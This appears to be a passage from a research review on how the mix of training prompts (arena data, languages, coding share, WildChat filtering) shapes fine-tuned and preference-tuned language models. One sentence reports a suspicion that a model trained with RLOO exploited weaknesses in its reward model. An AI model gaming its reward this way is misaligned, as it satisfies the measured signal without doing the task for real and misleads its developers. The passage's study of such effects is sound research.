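All three runs started from the same base model, so differences in pretraining can't explain the gain. But this was supervised fine-tuning, so the models learned from the arena answers as well as the prompts. If those answers came from stronger models than the answers in Cohere's collection did, or had a style that GPT-4o rates highly, the win rate could have risen even if the prompts had been the same.

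A cleaner comparison would have one model write new answers to both sets of prompts before training. The earlier comparison of LMSYS prompts with synthetic ones did roughly this, and again the model trained on LMSYS prompts did better on LMSYS prompts. The prompts therefore probably account for some of the gain here, but how much is unknown.

The result is harder to interpret because the judge was GPT-4o. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. A higher win rate might thus mean that the answers appealed more to GPT-4o without being more correct.

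The test prompts also came from the same site as the training data. That is reasonable for a study of overfitting, which measures how much a developer gains by training on data that resembles the test, but it means the 49.9% win rate measures performance only on arena prompts. Because users repeat so many questions, the training data may also have included close copies of some test prompts.

LMArena, which runs the site, objects to how Singh and colleagues describe the result. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a model, with no human votes, and calls it "not representative of Chatbot Arena." LMArena therefore rejects the claim that arena data can improve performance in the arena itself by 112%, the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%.

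LMArena is right that no human voted on these models. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the arena's, but a correlation across existing models may not hold for a model trained on data that resembles the test. The objection doesn't affect the narrower finding that training on more arena data made GPT-4o more likely to prefer the model's answers to arena prompts.

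A live test could have settled the dispute with fairly few votes. The arena's score is a model's Bradley–Terry strength multiplied by 400/ln 10, or about 174, so a model that wins 23.5% of its battles against an opponent scores 205 points below it, and one that wins 49.9% is about level. Singh and colleagues give the standard error of a score after n votes as roughly 347/√n, which is 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. If even a fifth of the gain on ArenaHard had carried over to human voters, entering the 0% and 70% models in the arena would almost certainly have revealed it.

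### How much voters reward length and formatting

Style matters to human voters as well as to model judges. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tried to separate a model's style from the substance of its answers by adding four features to the usual Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. The z's are the differences between their answers in length and in the number of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. The γ's measure how much each difference affects the vote. Fitting the β's and γ's together gives each model a strength adjusted for its style.

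Each difference is relative to the total. For length, it is

(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

so answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal (a difference of 0.02), while answers of 20 and 40 tokens are far apart (0.33). LMSYS then normalized the features so that it could compare their coefficients. Length had by far the largest, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031, headers at 0.024 and bold text at 0.019.

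If one unit of the normalized feature is one standard deviation, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the time between two equally strong models, instead of 50%. This equals an advantage of about 43 points on the arena's scale. The same difference in the number of lists raises the chance of winning only to 51%. When the statistical model omits length, the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists is a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

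After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Training on the raw votes would probably make a model's answers longer, whatever the mix of topics in the prompts.

LMSYS acknowledges that these are correlations. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and may also be more correct, in which case the adjustment penalizes the model for something useful. LMSYS proposed randomized trials to measure the effect of style directly. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later added emoji and emotional tone to the features, but its analysis is also observational.

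Voters' preference for longer answers seems to depend more on who the voters are, or on a habit they show across many kinds of prompts, than on the exact prompt mix. LMArena found that the style coefficients stayed fairly stable over time, even as hard prompts and coding became more common. However, the coefficients could also have stayed stable because opposite changes in different categories canceled out. The arena's voters are also a selected group, and their preferences go beyond format to include a dislike of refusals.

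### The arena version of Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of a model tuned for these voters came in April 2025, when Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and reported an LMArena score of 1417. The score belonged to "an experimental chat version," which Meta did not release. Interconnects' *Llama 4* notes that many people had seen Maverick behave very differently in the arena than on other services, even with Meta's recommended instructions.

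LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles and said that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena added the released version, it ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

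Meta denied cheating. A spokesperson described the model as a "chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena," AI News reports. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had included "Experimental" in the model's name there.

The case shows that two versions of a model can differ greatly in style and in their appeal to arena voters. It reveals little about the effect of prompts, because the announcement doesn't describe how Meta trained the experimental version. Meta says that for the released version, it discarded more than half of the fine-tuning data as too easy, concentrated reinforcement learning on medium and hard prompts, and finished with a light round of DPO. Meta may have trained the experimental version on a different mix of prompts, but different answers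 or a different reward could also have produced its long, cheerful replies.

Meta may also have used the arena to choose between versions. Singh and colleagues identified 27 unreleased Meta models there before Llama 4 was released, mostly by asking each model who had trained it. If a developer tests many versions and keeps the one voters like best, the arena's prompts influence the final model even if none appear in its training data. LMArena defends such testing as helping developers find their best models, and says it is open to every developer as far as capacity allows.

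Under Arena's April 2026 policy, a developer must confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until Arena can retest it. This policy would prevent a repeat of the Maverick case, but a developer can still tune the released model itself to suit arena voters.

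## Does the dominance of English make models worse in other languages?

Most preference data is in English, yet tuning a model on English alone usually makes it somewhat better in other languages too, though less than tuning on prompts in those languages would. The clearest harm is that models tuned mostly on English start responding in English to prompts in other languages. The evidence about safety and cultural defaults is thinner, and it comes from comparing existing models, not from changing the prompts used to tune them.

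### Early evidence from finished models

InstructGPT's occasional success in languages other than English is weak evidence, because Ouyang and colleagues gave only a few examples and did not measure how often the model succeeded.

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) took more careful measurements, comparing two 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, with seven chat models that various developers had built on them. On multiple-choice reading questions in nine languages, tuning raised scores in most languages and never lowered them significantly.

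Results were mixed on a harder test, which required finding the answer in a passage. Tülu 2 and Starling improved in most languages, while Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. Ryan and colleagues attribute this difference to the fine-tuning data. About 13% of Tülu 2's SFT examples were in languages other than English, although its developers had meant to train on English. Zephyr's SFT data was 99.9% English. All four final chat models did worse than their base models in Bengali, which had 71 examples among Tülu 2's 1.3 million and none in Zephyr's data.

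Starling and Zephyr both started from Mistral, so differences in pretraining can't explain why one improved and the other declined. But their tuning data differed in much more than language, and these language shares describe the SFT data, not the preference prompts.

The same study found a gap between dialects of English. The models had to guess a secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints about it. All the base models did badly, at about 5% for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral, whether the players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. One SFT version of Mistral gained 29.3 percentage points on American transcripts, 20.3 on Nigerian and 15.2 on Indian. Preference tuning changed these scores much less.

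At least part of the gap may have existed before SFT, which then made it visible. A base model that can hardly play the game will score near zero on every dialect, even if it understands American English best.

### Adding languages to preference training

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, varied the languages in the prompt pool. They started from Aya 23 8B, a Cohere model that had gone through SFT in 23 languages but no preference training. They took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT and machine-translated them into the other 22 languages. Three of their pools were the same size, about 50,000 prompts. The first was all English, the second had 10,000 prompts in each of five languages (English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese), and the third had about 2,200 in each of the 23. A fourth, larger pool had 10,000 in each of the 23.

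They trained a model on each pool with DPO and another with RLOO, a form of RLHF. They then used GPT-4 Turbo to compare each trained model's answers with the original Aya model's on 200 test prompts per language. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Training prompts | DPO, English | DPO, all 23 languages | RLOO, English | RLOO, all 23 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
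| 50,000 in English | +18.5 | +2.7 | +9.0 | +7.5 |
| 50,000 in 5 languages | +22.0 | +4.7 | +25.0 | +18.6 |
| 50,000 in 23 languages | +8.0 | +9.9 | +16.0 | +16.0 |
| 230,000 in 23 languages | +26.5 | +11.2 | +18.0 | +16.4 |

Each figure in the English columns is based on 200 prompts and has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so most of the differences within those columns could be due to chance. The averages cover 4,600 answers each and are much more reliable.

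With English-only prompts, DPO improved performance by 18.5 points in English but by an average of 2.0 points in the other 22 languages. RLOO's gains were more even, at 9.0 points in English and an average of 7.3 in the others. How much other languages gain from English training therefore seems to depend on the training method as well as the prompts.

Adding four languages also helped languages that were still missing from the pool. After RLOO on the five-language pool, the average gain in the 18 remaining languages was 19.4 points. Going from five languages to 23 added nothing on this test, but it raised the win rate on a separate summarization test from 65.1% to 70.7%.

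The RLOO runs are the better test of the prompt mix. For DPO, Dang and colleagues built the comparisons from the answers of two Cohere models. One answered in the prompt's language, and the other answered in English and had its answer machine-translated. The reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time, so adding languages to the DPO pool also added many comparisons that train a model to avoid translated-sounding text. RLOO doesn't use these pairs, because the model writes its own answers during training. The three smaller runs used the same reward model, starting model and number of prompts, and differed only in their languages.

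This is good evidence that training on an all-English pool sacrifices some quality in other languages. But the prompts were translations, so every language had the same topics. The experiment can't show what a model would gain from training on the questions that people in Turkey or Vietnam actually ask. It is also hard to repeat because, according to *CAPO* (2025), the preference dataset was never released.

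A more recent experiment, in *CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026), found a much smaller advantage. EuroLLM-9B, a European multilingual model, wrote 64 answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and a reward model trained only on English preferences scored them. The researchers then used a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to each prompt for DPO. They did this with English prompts and again with translations, and tested the resulting models on reading comprehension, knowledge, grammar and similar tasks. The table shows the change from the original model in points.

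| Language tested | DPO on English prompts | DPO on prompts in that language |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| German | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Spanish | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| French | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Italian | −0.7 | +3.6 |
| Dutch | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Prompts in the tested language did better than English prompts in four of the six languages, but their average advantage depends on Italian. Without Italian, English prompts have a slightly higher average gain, 0.6 points against 0.3. All six languages are European and use the Latin alphabet, so English training should carry over to them unusually well.

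Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) covered more distant languages in *English is Not All You Need*, though they studied supervised fine-tuning, not preference training. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters in 220 runs, using mathematics problems or API calls (commands to outside software) in up to ten languages. Every language in a mix had the same number of examples, all translations of the same material.

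Adding one language to English raised accuracy in that language by a median of 8.4 points in mathematics and 9.3 in API calls. The gains were 1.6 and 3.4 points in languages still absent from the training data, and 3.4 and 0.9 in English. When trained on six or more languages, the larger models did as well in Spanish or Japanese without any examples in that language as they did when trained on English plus that language. They more often needed Bengali or Swahili examples to do as well in those languages. Some of the gain may come from extra training, because a bilingual mix contained twice as many examples as the English one, although the problems were the same.

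### Answering in the wrong language

A user who writes in Korean normally expects an answer in Korean. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models answer in the user's language, using 2,600 prompts in 15 languages. An answer passed only if an automatic language detector identified every line as being in that language.

The chat version of Llama 2 70B passed 48.3% of the time on average and never in Korean. Llama 3 70B did no better, at 46.0%. GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ both passed about 99% of the time, as did Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released a few months after Llama 3. English answers to Korean questions are therefore mostly a problem in older or narrowly tuned models.

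Comparison with the base models suggests that tuning caused the problem. In Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese, the Llama 2 base model passed 98.5% of the time and the chat version 6.0%. For Llama 3, the rates were 94.7% and 12.1%. But the rate for Cohere's Command R rose from 85.9% before tuning to 99.6% after.

Marchisio and colleagues then tuned the Command R base model, once with English data and once with other languages added. The multilingual version's SFT data was still 90% English, and its preference data was half English. In the table, "own language" means the user writes in a language and expects an answer in the same language. "On request" means an English prompt asks for an answer in another language.

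| Training | Own language | On request |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.2% | 1.1% |
| English SFT | 77.8% | 78.3% |
| English SFT and preference tuning | 74.3% | 85.7% |
| Multilingual SFT | 98.3% | 78.2% |
| Multilingual SFT and preference tuning | 98.9% | 89.4% |

English preference tuning made the model better at answering in French when asked to, but slightly worse at doing so when the user simply wrote in French. This makes sense if every training example pairs an English prompt with an English answer. Such examples fit both the rule "answer in the user's language" and the rule "answer in English", and only examples in other languages can distinguish the two. Similarly, in the experiment with multiple-choice hints by Soubki and colleagues, the model kept a shortcut that had worked in training.

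*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B often answered in English when it should have used another language, while a version tuned on multilingual instructions hardly ever did. Fairly few examples are enough to fix this problem.

SFT accounts for most of the difference in the Command R experiment. English preference tuning lowered the pass rate by a further 3.5 points. The experiment did not include a run with multilingual SFT followed by English preference tuning. That combination is probably the most useful one for a developer who has multilingual example answers but only English comparisons. The multilingual runs added to the English data instead of replacing some of it, so they changed the amount of training as well as the mix.

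Models also insert single foreign words into otherwise correct answers, and preference tuning may do more harm here. Among answers without a whole line in the wrong language, the share with no stray foreign words fell from 96.2% to 90.9% after English preference tuning. It also fell after multilingual preference tuning, from 95.5% to 93.4%, so English data can't be the only cause.

These slips tend to happen where the model has several likely next tokens. In 15 Chinese answers from Command R, Marchisio and colleagues found nine places where the model switched to English. It had an average of 3.6 likely next tokens at those places, compared with 1.6 elsewhere. Making word choice less random reduces the slips without new training.

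### Reward models outside English

A developer can translate prompts cheaply, but still needs a way to judge the answers. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated about 2,900 English comparisons into 23 languages and checked how often reward models and chat models acting as judges picked the answer that people had preferred. Every model tested did worse in the other languages than in English. The average drop was 3 points for chat models, and over 8 points for reward models that output a score and for models trained with DPO. The worst drops exceeded 13 points.

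Suppose a reward model labels 80% of English comparisons correctly and 72% of Turkish ones. For every 100 comparisons, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 60 in English and by 44 in Turkish, so the same number of Turkish comparisons provides about a quarter less net signal. More comparisons will make up for random errors, but if the reward model consistently prefers the wrong kind of answer in Turkish, training on more Turkish prompts will make the Turkish answers worse.

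Dang and colleagues may have encountered this problem. Their RLOO run on 230,000 prompts got worse after half a pass through the data. They suspect the model was exploiting weaknesses in the reward model across more languages and prompts, but they did not test this explanation.

Part of the measured gap comes from the translations, since reward models scored 1 to 3 points higher when Gureja and colleagues used a better translation system. They also did not check whether a more accurate reward model produces a better chat model, and they cite earlier work in English in which it often did not.

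Reward models have improved a lot since then. The best judge in the 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 83.5% outside English. The reward model used for *CroCo* averages 88.2% across 23 languages, even though all its preference data was in English. It was built on the multilingual Qwen3-8B, so training on English comparisons could also improve its judgments in other languages Qwen3-8B had already been trained on.

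Zhang, Basirat and Elliott also point out that DPO only needs answers to be ranked correctly within each language. If a reward model scores every Danish answer two points too low, the error cancels in a comparison between two Danish answers, just as Z(x) did in the derivation of DPO.

*mR3* (2025) reports that reward models trained only on English did best on the English benchmark but fell behind on multilingual ones. The paper's 14-billion-parameter model, trained on many languages, averaged 85.0% across several benchmarks, 4.2 points above a multilingual reward model more than three times its size.

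### Which skills carry over

Instruction-following should carry over from English much better than style does. Much of following an instruction is the same in any language, such as noticing that the user wants three examples and giving three. Tone and idiom belong to a particular language, and a model can learn little about which Korean verb ending sounds rude from a comparison between two English answers.

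The experiments fit this idea only loosely. Dang and colleagues tested open-ended answers, where wording matters, and found a large benefit from adding languages. *CroCo* compared English and translated prompts, mostly on structured tests, and found little benefit. Dhaliwal and colleagues cite earlier studies in which multilingual training helped dialogue and summarization more than classification or reasoning. Among the ten best judges in *M-RewardBench*, accuracy was about 6 points lower outside English on ordinary chat and 2 points lower on reasoning.

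But none of these experiments scored tone or idiom separately. A win rate from GPT-4 Turbo combines correctness, completeness and style, so the larger gains on open-ended answers could have come from any of the three. Native speakers could settle this by rating the Korean written by models trained on English prompts and by models trained on Korean prompts, using answers with the same content.

### Safety behavior

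The evidence on safety is more about the judges than the chat models. The ten best judges tested by Gureja and colleagues were on average about 6 points less accurate on safety comparisons outside English. Llama 3 70B improved by 2.9 points, while two others lost more than 11. A judge that often rates a harmful answer above a refusal in Hindi would be poorly suited to training a chat model to refuse in Hindi. But Gureja and colleagues did not train a chat model or change a prompt pool, so their results show only a gap in judging.

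The labels are also open to question. When native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish checked a sample, they disagreed with the original English labels 13% to 20% of the time. In most of these cases, they had picked a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. The researchers treated these choices as mistakes, discussed them with the annotators and updated the labels, after which agreement rose to between 94% and 98%. This is reasonable for testing one fixed safety standard, but it means the benchmark can't measure whether people in different countries want a model to refuse different things.

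Dang and colleagues' experiment could have measured how the share of each language affects refusals, but it used general prompts and did not count refusals. To test this properly, researchers would train models on the same harmful and harmless requests in different mixes of languages, then count refusals in each language. Without such a test, a gap in refusals between languages might come from the preference prompts or from how little of a language the model saw in pretraining.

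### Whose opinions are the default?

A model can write fluent Arabic and still answer questions as an American would. Ryan and colleagues gave their nine models 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had also answered, then compared the probability each model gave to each answer with the share of people who had chosen it.

Before tuning, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerians' answers than to Americans', but Llama 2 Chat's were 3.5 points closer to Americans'. The gap in favor of Americans also grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points relative to Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 points relative to China, but it did not change significantly relative to Germany or Australia. The other chat models shifted in similar ways.

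These shifts are modest, and the study does not test what causes them. Meta has not published Llama 2 Chat's tuning data, so the cause could be the language of the prompts, their topics, the raters or the example answers. Translating the prompts might not help, since a model can give American answers to survey questions in any language.

One of the study's results suggests that prompt topics matter. Ryan and colleagues took 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which one has the best flag, and had Starling's reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. The reward model's ranking closely matched Americans' opinions in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93 across the countries Gallup asked about. But the chat model trained with this reward model did not pick up that ranking, and the chat model's own ranking stayed close to those of other models built on Mistral.

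The researchers suggest that such questions probably did not come up in preference training, so the reward model's preferences among countries never affected the chat model. This fits the expectation that a model tends to keep its earlier behavior on prompts missing from the pool. They did not test the explanation by adding the questions to the pool. They also ranked the chat model's preferences by the probability it assigned to each sentence, which may differ from the answers it would give users.

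## What happens when the share of coding or another task is changed?

When developers put more of one task into supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the model usually gets better at that task. Preference training with DPO is much less predictable. In one set of experiments, a model's score on a coding test fell slightly when researchers removed coding prompts and fell much further when they raised the share of coding prompts to more than half.

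Developers can't rely on usage figures to choose a share for coding, since coding makes up about 4% of ChatGPT messages but 26% of arena prompts. In Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models, about 82% of the preference comparisons were general English, 7% were coding, 6% were reasoning and tool use, and 5% were other languages. A year later, the preference pool for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 Instruct had 16% coding, 13% science, and about 10% each of mathematics and safety.

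### Removing and upsampling tasks in Olmo 3

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the experiments behind that pool. Their base mix had 100,000 prompts, sampled almost uniformly from their collection. Seven other mixes each left out one kind of prompt, and three more combined 50,000 prompts from the base mix with 50,000 of a single kind. They trained the same SFT model with DPO on each mix and gave all the resulting models the same nine tests.

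No person compared the answers in Olmo 3's preference pairs. Some pairs were made without any judge, by taking the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a very small model, Qwen3 0.6B. For others, GPT-4.1 scored four models' answers, and the best and worst became the pair.

The table includes two coding tests, HumanEval+ (short Python functions) and LiveCodeBench (contest problems). It also includes AlpacaEval, in which a model judges answers to general requests.

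| Prompt mix | HumanEval+ | AlpacaEval | LiveCodeBench | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before DPO | 70.0 | 29.8 | 13.8 | 50.1 |
| Base mix | 68.5 | 45.4 | 17.0 | 54.3 |
| More chat | 68.3 | 44.7 | 15.6 | 53.0 |
| No mathematics | 67.0 | 42.9 | 20.4 | 54.4 |
| More mathematics | 66.7 | 42.6 | 17.5 | 53.3 |
| No code | 65.9 | 40.6 | 17.7 | 53.6 |
| No science | 60.0 | 39.6 | 19.8 | 52.8 |
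| No chat | 59.3 | 39.3 | 21.2 | 53.1 |
| More code | 51.7 | 36.3 | 18.0 | 51.1 |
| No safety | 51.0 | 35.4 | 18.1 | 51.0 |
| No instruction following | 48.3 | 34.8 | 18.7 | 50.3 |
| No miscellaneous prompts or prompts unused in SFT | 38.6 | 31.2 | 14.9 | 48.3 |

Removing safety prompts lowered the HumanEval+ score far more than removing code prompts did. Adding chat prompts did not raise the chat score. The halved share of other prompts in the pool can't fully explain the low HumanEval+ score with extra code, because adding chat or mathematics prompts also halved the share of the others and hardly changed HumanEval+.

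### Noise, or a cause the runs share?

Ettinger and colleagues measured how much each score varies when they test the same model again. The typical standard deviation was 0.46 points for HumanEval+ and 1.24 for AlpacaEval. The standard deviation of the difference between two models' scores is therefore about 0.65 points for HumanEval+ and 1.75 for AlpacaEval. The 0.7-point drop on AlpacaEval with extra chat prompts could easily be chance, but the 16.8-point drop on HumanEval+ with extra code could not.

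But these figures leave out variation between training runs. Two runs on the same mix can produce models with different scores because they use different samples of prompts, or the same prompts in a different order. This variation would need a standard deviation of about 10 points to explain the whole spread of HumanEval+ scores. That seems too large for ordinary DPO runs, though the only way to be sure is to train on the base mix several times.

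In the table, the 11 DPO runs rank in exactly the same order on HumanEval+ and AlpacaEval. If the two scores were unrelated, the odds of this would be one in 40 million. Something must be affecting both scores, and it is unlikely to be coding skill, because AlpacaEval is a general chat test and the runs rank quite differently on LiveCodeBench, which does test coding. The model trained without chat prompts had the best LiveCodeBench score. The shared cause might be a change in the style of the answers, or how far each run moved the model from its starting point. Either could result from the prompt mix or from chance differences between training runs.

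These two tests also account for most of the differences in the overall average. On the other seven, the runs average between 52.0 and 54.2, with the base mix at 53.5. Dropping code, mathematics, science or chat gives a slightly higher average than keeping them all.

Ettinger and colleagues conclude that a prompt's subject does not reliably predict which skill will improve. They attribute this to DPO training a model on the contrast between two answers, which may be unrelated to the prompt's subject. For example, if both answers to a coding question contain working code, they may differ mainly in how they explain it.

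This fits the general finding but is less convincing for code. In a related comparison, where both Qwen models reasoned at length before answering, the large model scored 90.9 on HumanEval+ and the small one scored 14.8, the widest gap among the ten tests. Coding prompts should therefore have produced many pairs with one working program and one broken one. The mixing runs used answers without that reasoning, so the gap there may have been smaller.

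Changing the answers had effects about as large as changing the prompts. When the researchers included weak models' answers among those GPT-4.1 compared, and always used the worst as the rejected answer, the average rose from 55.4 to 57.4. Combining these pairs with the large-model/small-model pairs raised it to 60.4. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), however, finds that the quality of the preferred answer matters most and that the quality of the rejected one has limited impact. Both findings give developers little reason to expect that adding coding prompts without checking the answers will improve a model's coding.

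The amount of data also complicates the choice of a mix. In Olmo 3's tests, AlpacaEval stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on a mathematics competition were still rising. The researchers chose the final mix from nine they had designed by hand, and they report that their hand-made mixes beat the base mix. Picking the best of nine tends to overstate how good the winner is, because even if all nine were equally good, the top one would on average score about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise above the group's mean.

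*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) also found that the best mixture for DPO depends on the task. It combined the better parts of five public preference datasets into one that was 30% smaller than the dataset used for Tülu 3, and models trained on it did better across 14 benchmarks. But it selected examples by quality and difficulty as well as task, so the result doesn't show that the mix of tasks caused the gain.

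### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are more predictable

For supervised fine-tuning, Ettinger and colleagues added up to 100,000 examples of one kind to a base mix of 100,000, using the older OLMo 2 as the starting model. Here the subject of the added data mostly predicted what improved:

| Added examples | Matching test | Base mix | With added examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | AlpacaEval | 5.8 | 19.2 |
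| Instruction following | IFEval | 61.7 | 74.1 |
| Mathematics | MATH | 6.6 | 14.2 |
| Code | HumanEval+ | 23.2 | 26.8 |

SFT on worked mathematics trains the model to write worked mathematics, but in DPO the same subject matter can appear in both the preferred and rejected answers, so its effect can largely cancel out.

However, adding instruction-following data in SFT had the side effect of lowering HumanEval+ from 23.2 to 14.6, and adding safety data lowered it to 14.0. Removing safety prompts in DPO also lowered this score, so it would be hard to explain both safety results by what safety data teaches about programming.

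The effect of coding data can also depend on its source. In tests for Olmo 3's reasoning model, the researchers replaced the coding examples in the base mix with examples from other sources. One replacement raised the score on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, from 34.7 to 37.8, while another lowered it to 26.2. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) varied how SFT examples were selected and found a trade-off between math and code. Selection tuned for math gave 42.5% on a math competition test and 20.4% on LiveCodeBench, while selection tuned for code gave 28.3% and 25.2%.

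The harm from narrow training is clearer in reinforcement learning. When Ettinger and colleagues trained only on instructions that a program could check, such as a required number of words, the model got better at following them, but its score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, fell. Training on a mix of tasks improved instruction following by a similar amount without the loss in chat. The mix included open-ended chat prompts scored by another model, so answers that met the constraints but read badly no longer earned a high reward on every prompt.

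Mixing didn't completely remove the problem. The researchers later extended the mixed training of their largest reasoning model from 750 steps to 2,300. The model's score on a harder instruction-following test rose from 47.6 to 68.1, but its AlpacaEval score dropped by five points.

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the shares more directly in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, scored for correctness, and WildChat prompts, scored by a reward model. Training on mathematics alone gave averages of 61.3 on mathematics tests and 3.3 on chat tests, while training on chat alone gave 54.8 and 47.9.

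They then tried mixes with 10%, 50% and 90% mathematics. Mathematics scores rose steadily with the share of mathematics, but even the 90% mix did worse than mathematics alone. Chat scores did not rise steadily with the share of chat prompts. This experiment is closer to ordinary preference training than most of the reinforcement-learning evidence, because its chat reward came from a model of human preferences. But changing the mix also changed how much of the training used a correctness check.

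Cai and colleagues traced part of the interference to the updates themselves. The gradient for a task is the direction in which a small change to the parameters alters its objective fastest. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for mathematics and chat, the tasks conflict when

g₁ · g₂ < 0

because a step that helps one then harms the other. Their remedy removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other, separately in each component of the network. With three tasks and the same prompts, this raised a Llama model's average from 27.3 to 32.6, but a Qwen model's only from 44.6 to 45.0. Some of the harm from mixing tasks can therefore be repaired without touching the shares, at least in some models.

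Similar tasks seem to mix more easily. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) kept the budget near 220,000 logic problems and found that combining two kinds of reasoning was more stable than training on either alone. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared training on several reasoning subjects with training on mathematics only, using 30 competition problems and 64 attempts at each. The broader training helped on 16 problems and hurt on 11. This difference could easily be luck, but the result is evidence against a large loss from mixing.

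Heavy specialization in code can also affect how a model responds in ordinary conversation. Ettinger and colleagues excluded Essential AI's Rnj-1 Instruct from their comparisons partly because it wrote code even on chat tests of instruction following and safety. A coding habit carried over from training prompts could explain this, but so could pretraining on a great deal of code.

### Capping and filtering WildChat

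Developers also change the mix by discarding prompts. Ettinger and colleagues limited WildChat to 35% of their preference mix early on and explained in a footnote: "If you read Wildchat prompts for a month, you would too." They based the limit on judgment rather than a test. WildChat made up only about 12% of the final pool for Olmo 3 Instruct.

They also labeled prompts by topic, using the categories from OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, and removed or reduced topics of little use to their model, such as image requests and excess greetings. They say this improved the model's behavior, but they judged that by trying the model on their own questions, so there are no scores to compare with those from the mixing runs.

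Of 74,997 newly added WildChat prompts, 36,417 remained after all the filters. One step, "domain filtering," removed 48% of the new prompts, compared with 15% of the WildChat prompts that the team had already used for Tülu 3. It is unclear how much of this was due to topic, since the description of that step for chat data includes removing conversations tagged as unsafe, and the published counts don't list the topic filter separately.

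For reinforcement learning, the researchers capped each role-play character at 10 appearances. In an intermediate set of 57,819 general prompts, a character called Natsuki had appeared 1,284 times and three others about 1,000 times each. The cap resembles a limit on each user's contribution, but it also works when one person writes from many IP addresses.

### What reweighting can and cannot fix

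A developer can give rare prompts more weight instead of discarding common ones. In the earlier pool of 10,000 comparisons, 500 came from a minority group. If the developer wants each group to count for half, each minority comparison needs a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10 and each majority comparison a weight of 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53. Showing the minority's comparisons more often during training has the same effect on average.

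The price is a less reliable estimate. Statisticians measure it with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Here the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 52,600, so the effective size is 10,000² / 52,600, or about 1,900. The pool has effectively shrunk by a factor of 5.3, and the square root of 5.3 is 2.3, the same number as in Tang and colleagues' bound for this split.

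Weighting the comparisons can correct a compromise that favors the majority. In the earlier example of the single length setting, weighting the two groups equally would give 6 instead of 9.6. But weighting adds no information about the minority, which still has only 500 comparisons. If those happen to favor the wrong answer, the error now gets ten times the weight in training. The developer could instead reach an even split by collecting 9,000 more minority comparisons, which would also make the estimate for that group more precise.

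### Training for the worst-served group

A developer may not know the right weights in advance. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) therefore replaces the average loss in DPO with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimize over θ: the largest of L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, L_K(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g is the average loss on group g's comparisons. With the single length setting, this gives 6 whether the minority is 5% of the pool or 0.1%, because at 6 both groups' errors are equal and any move would make one of them worse.

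Training alternates between improving the model under the current group weights and raising the weights of groups with high losses. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) describes the method as also adjusting for group size so that small groups are not at a disadvantage. In the original experiments, the worst-off groups did better and the gaps between groups were smaller than with ordinary training.

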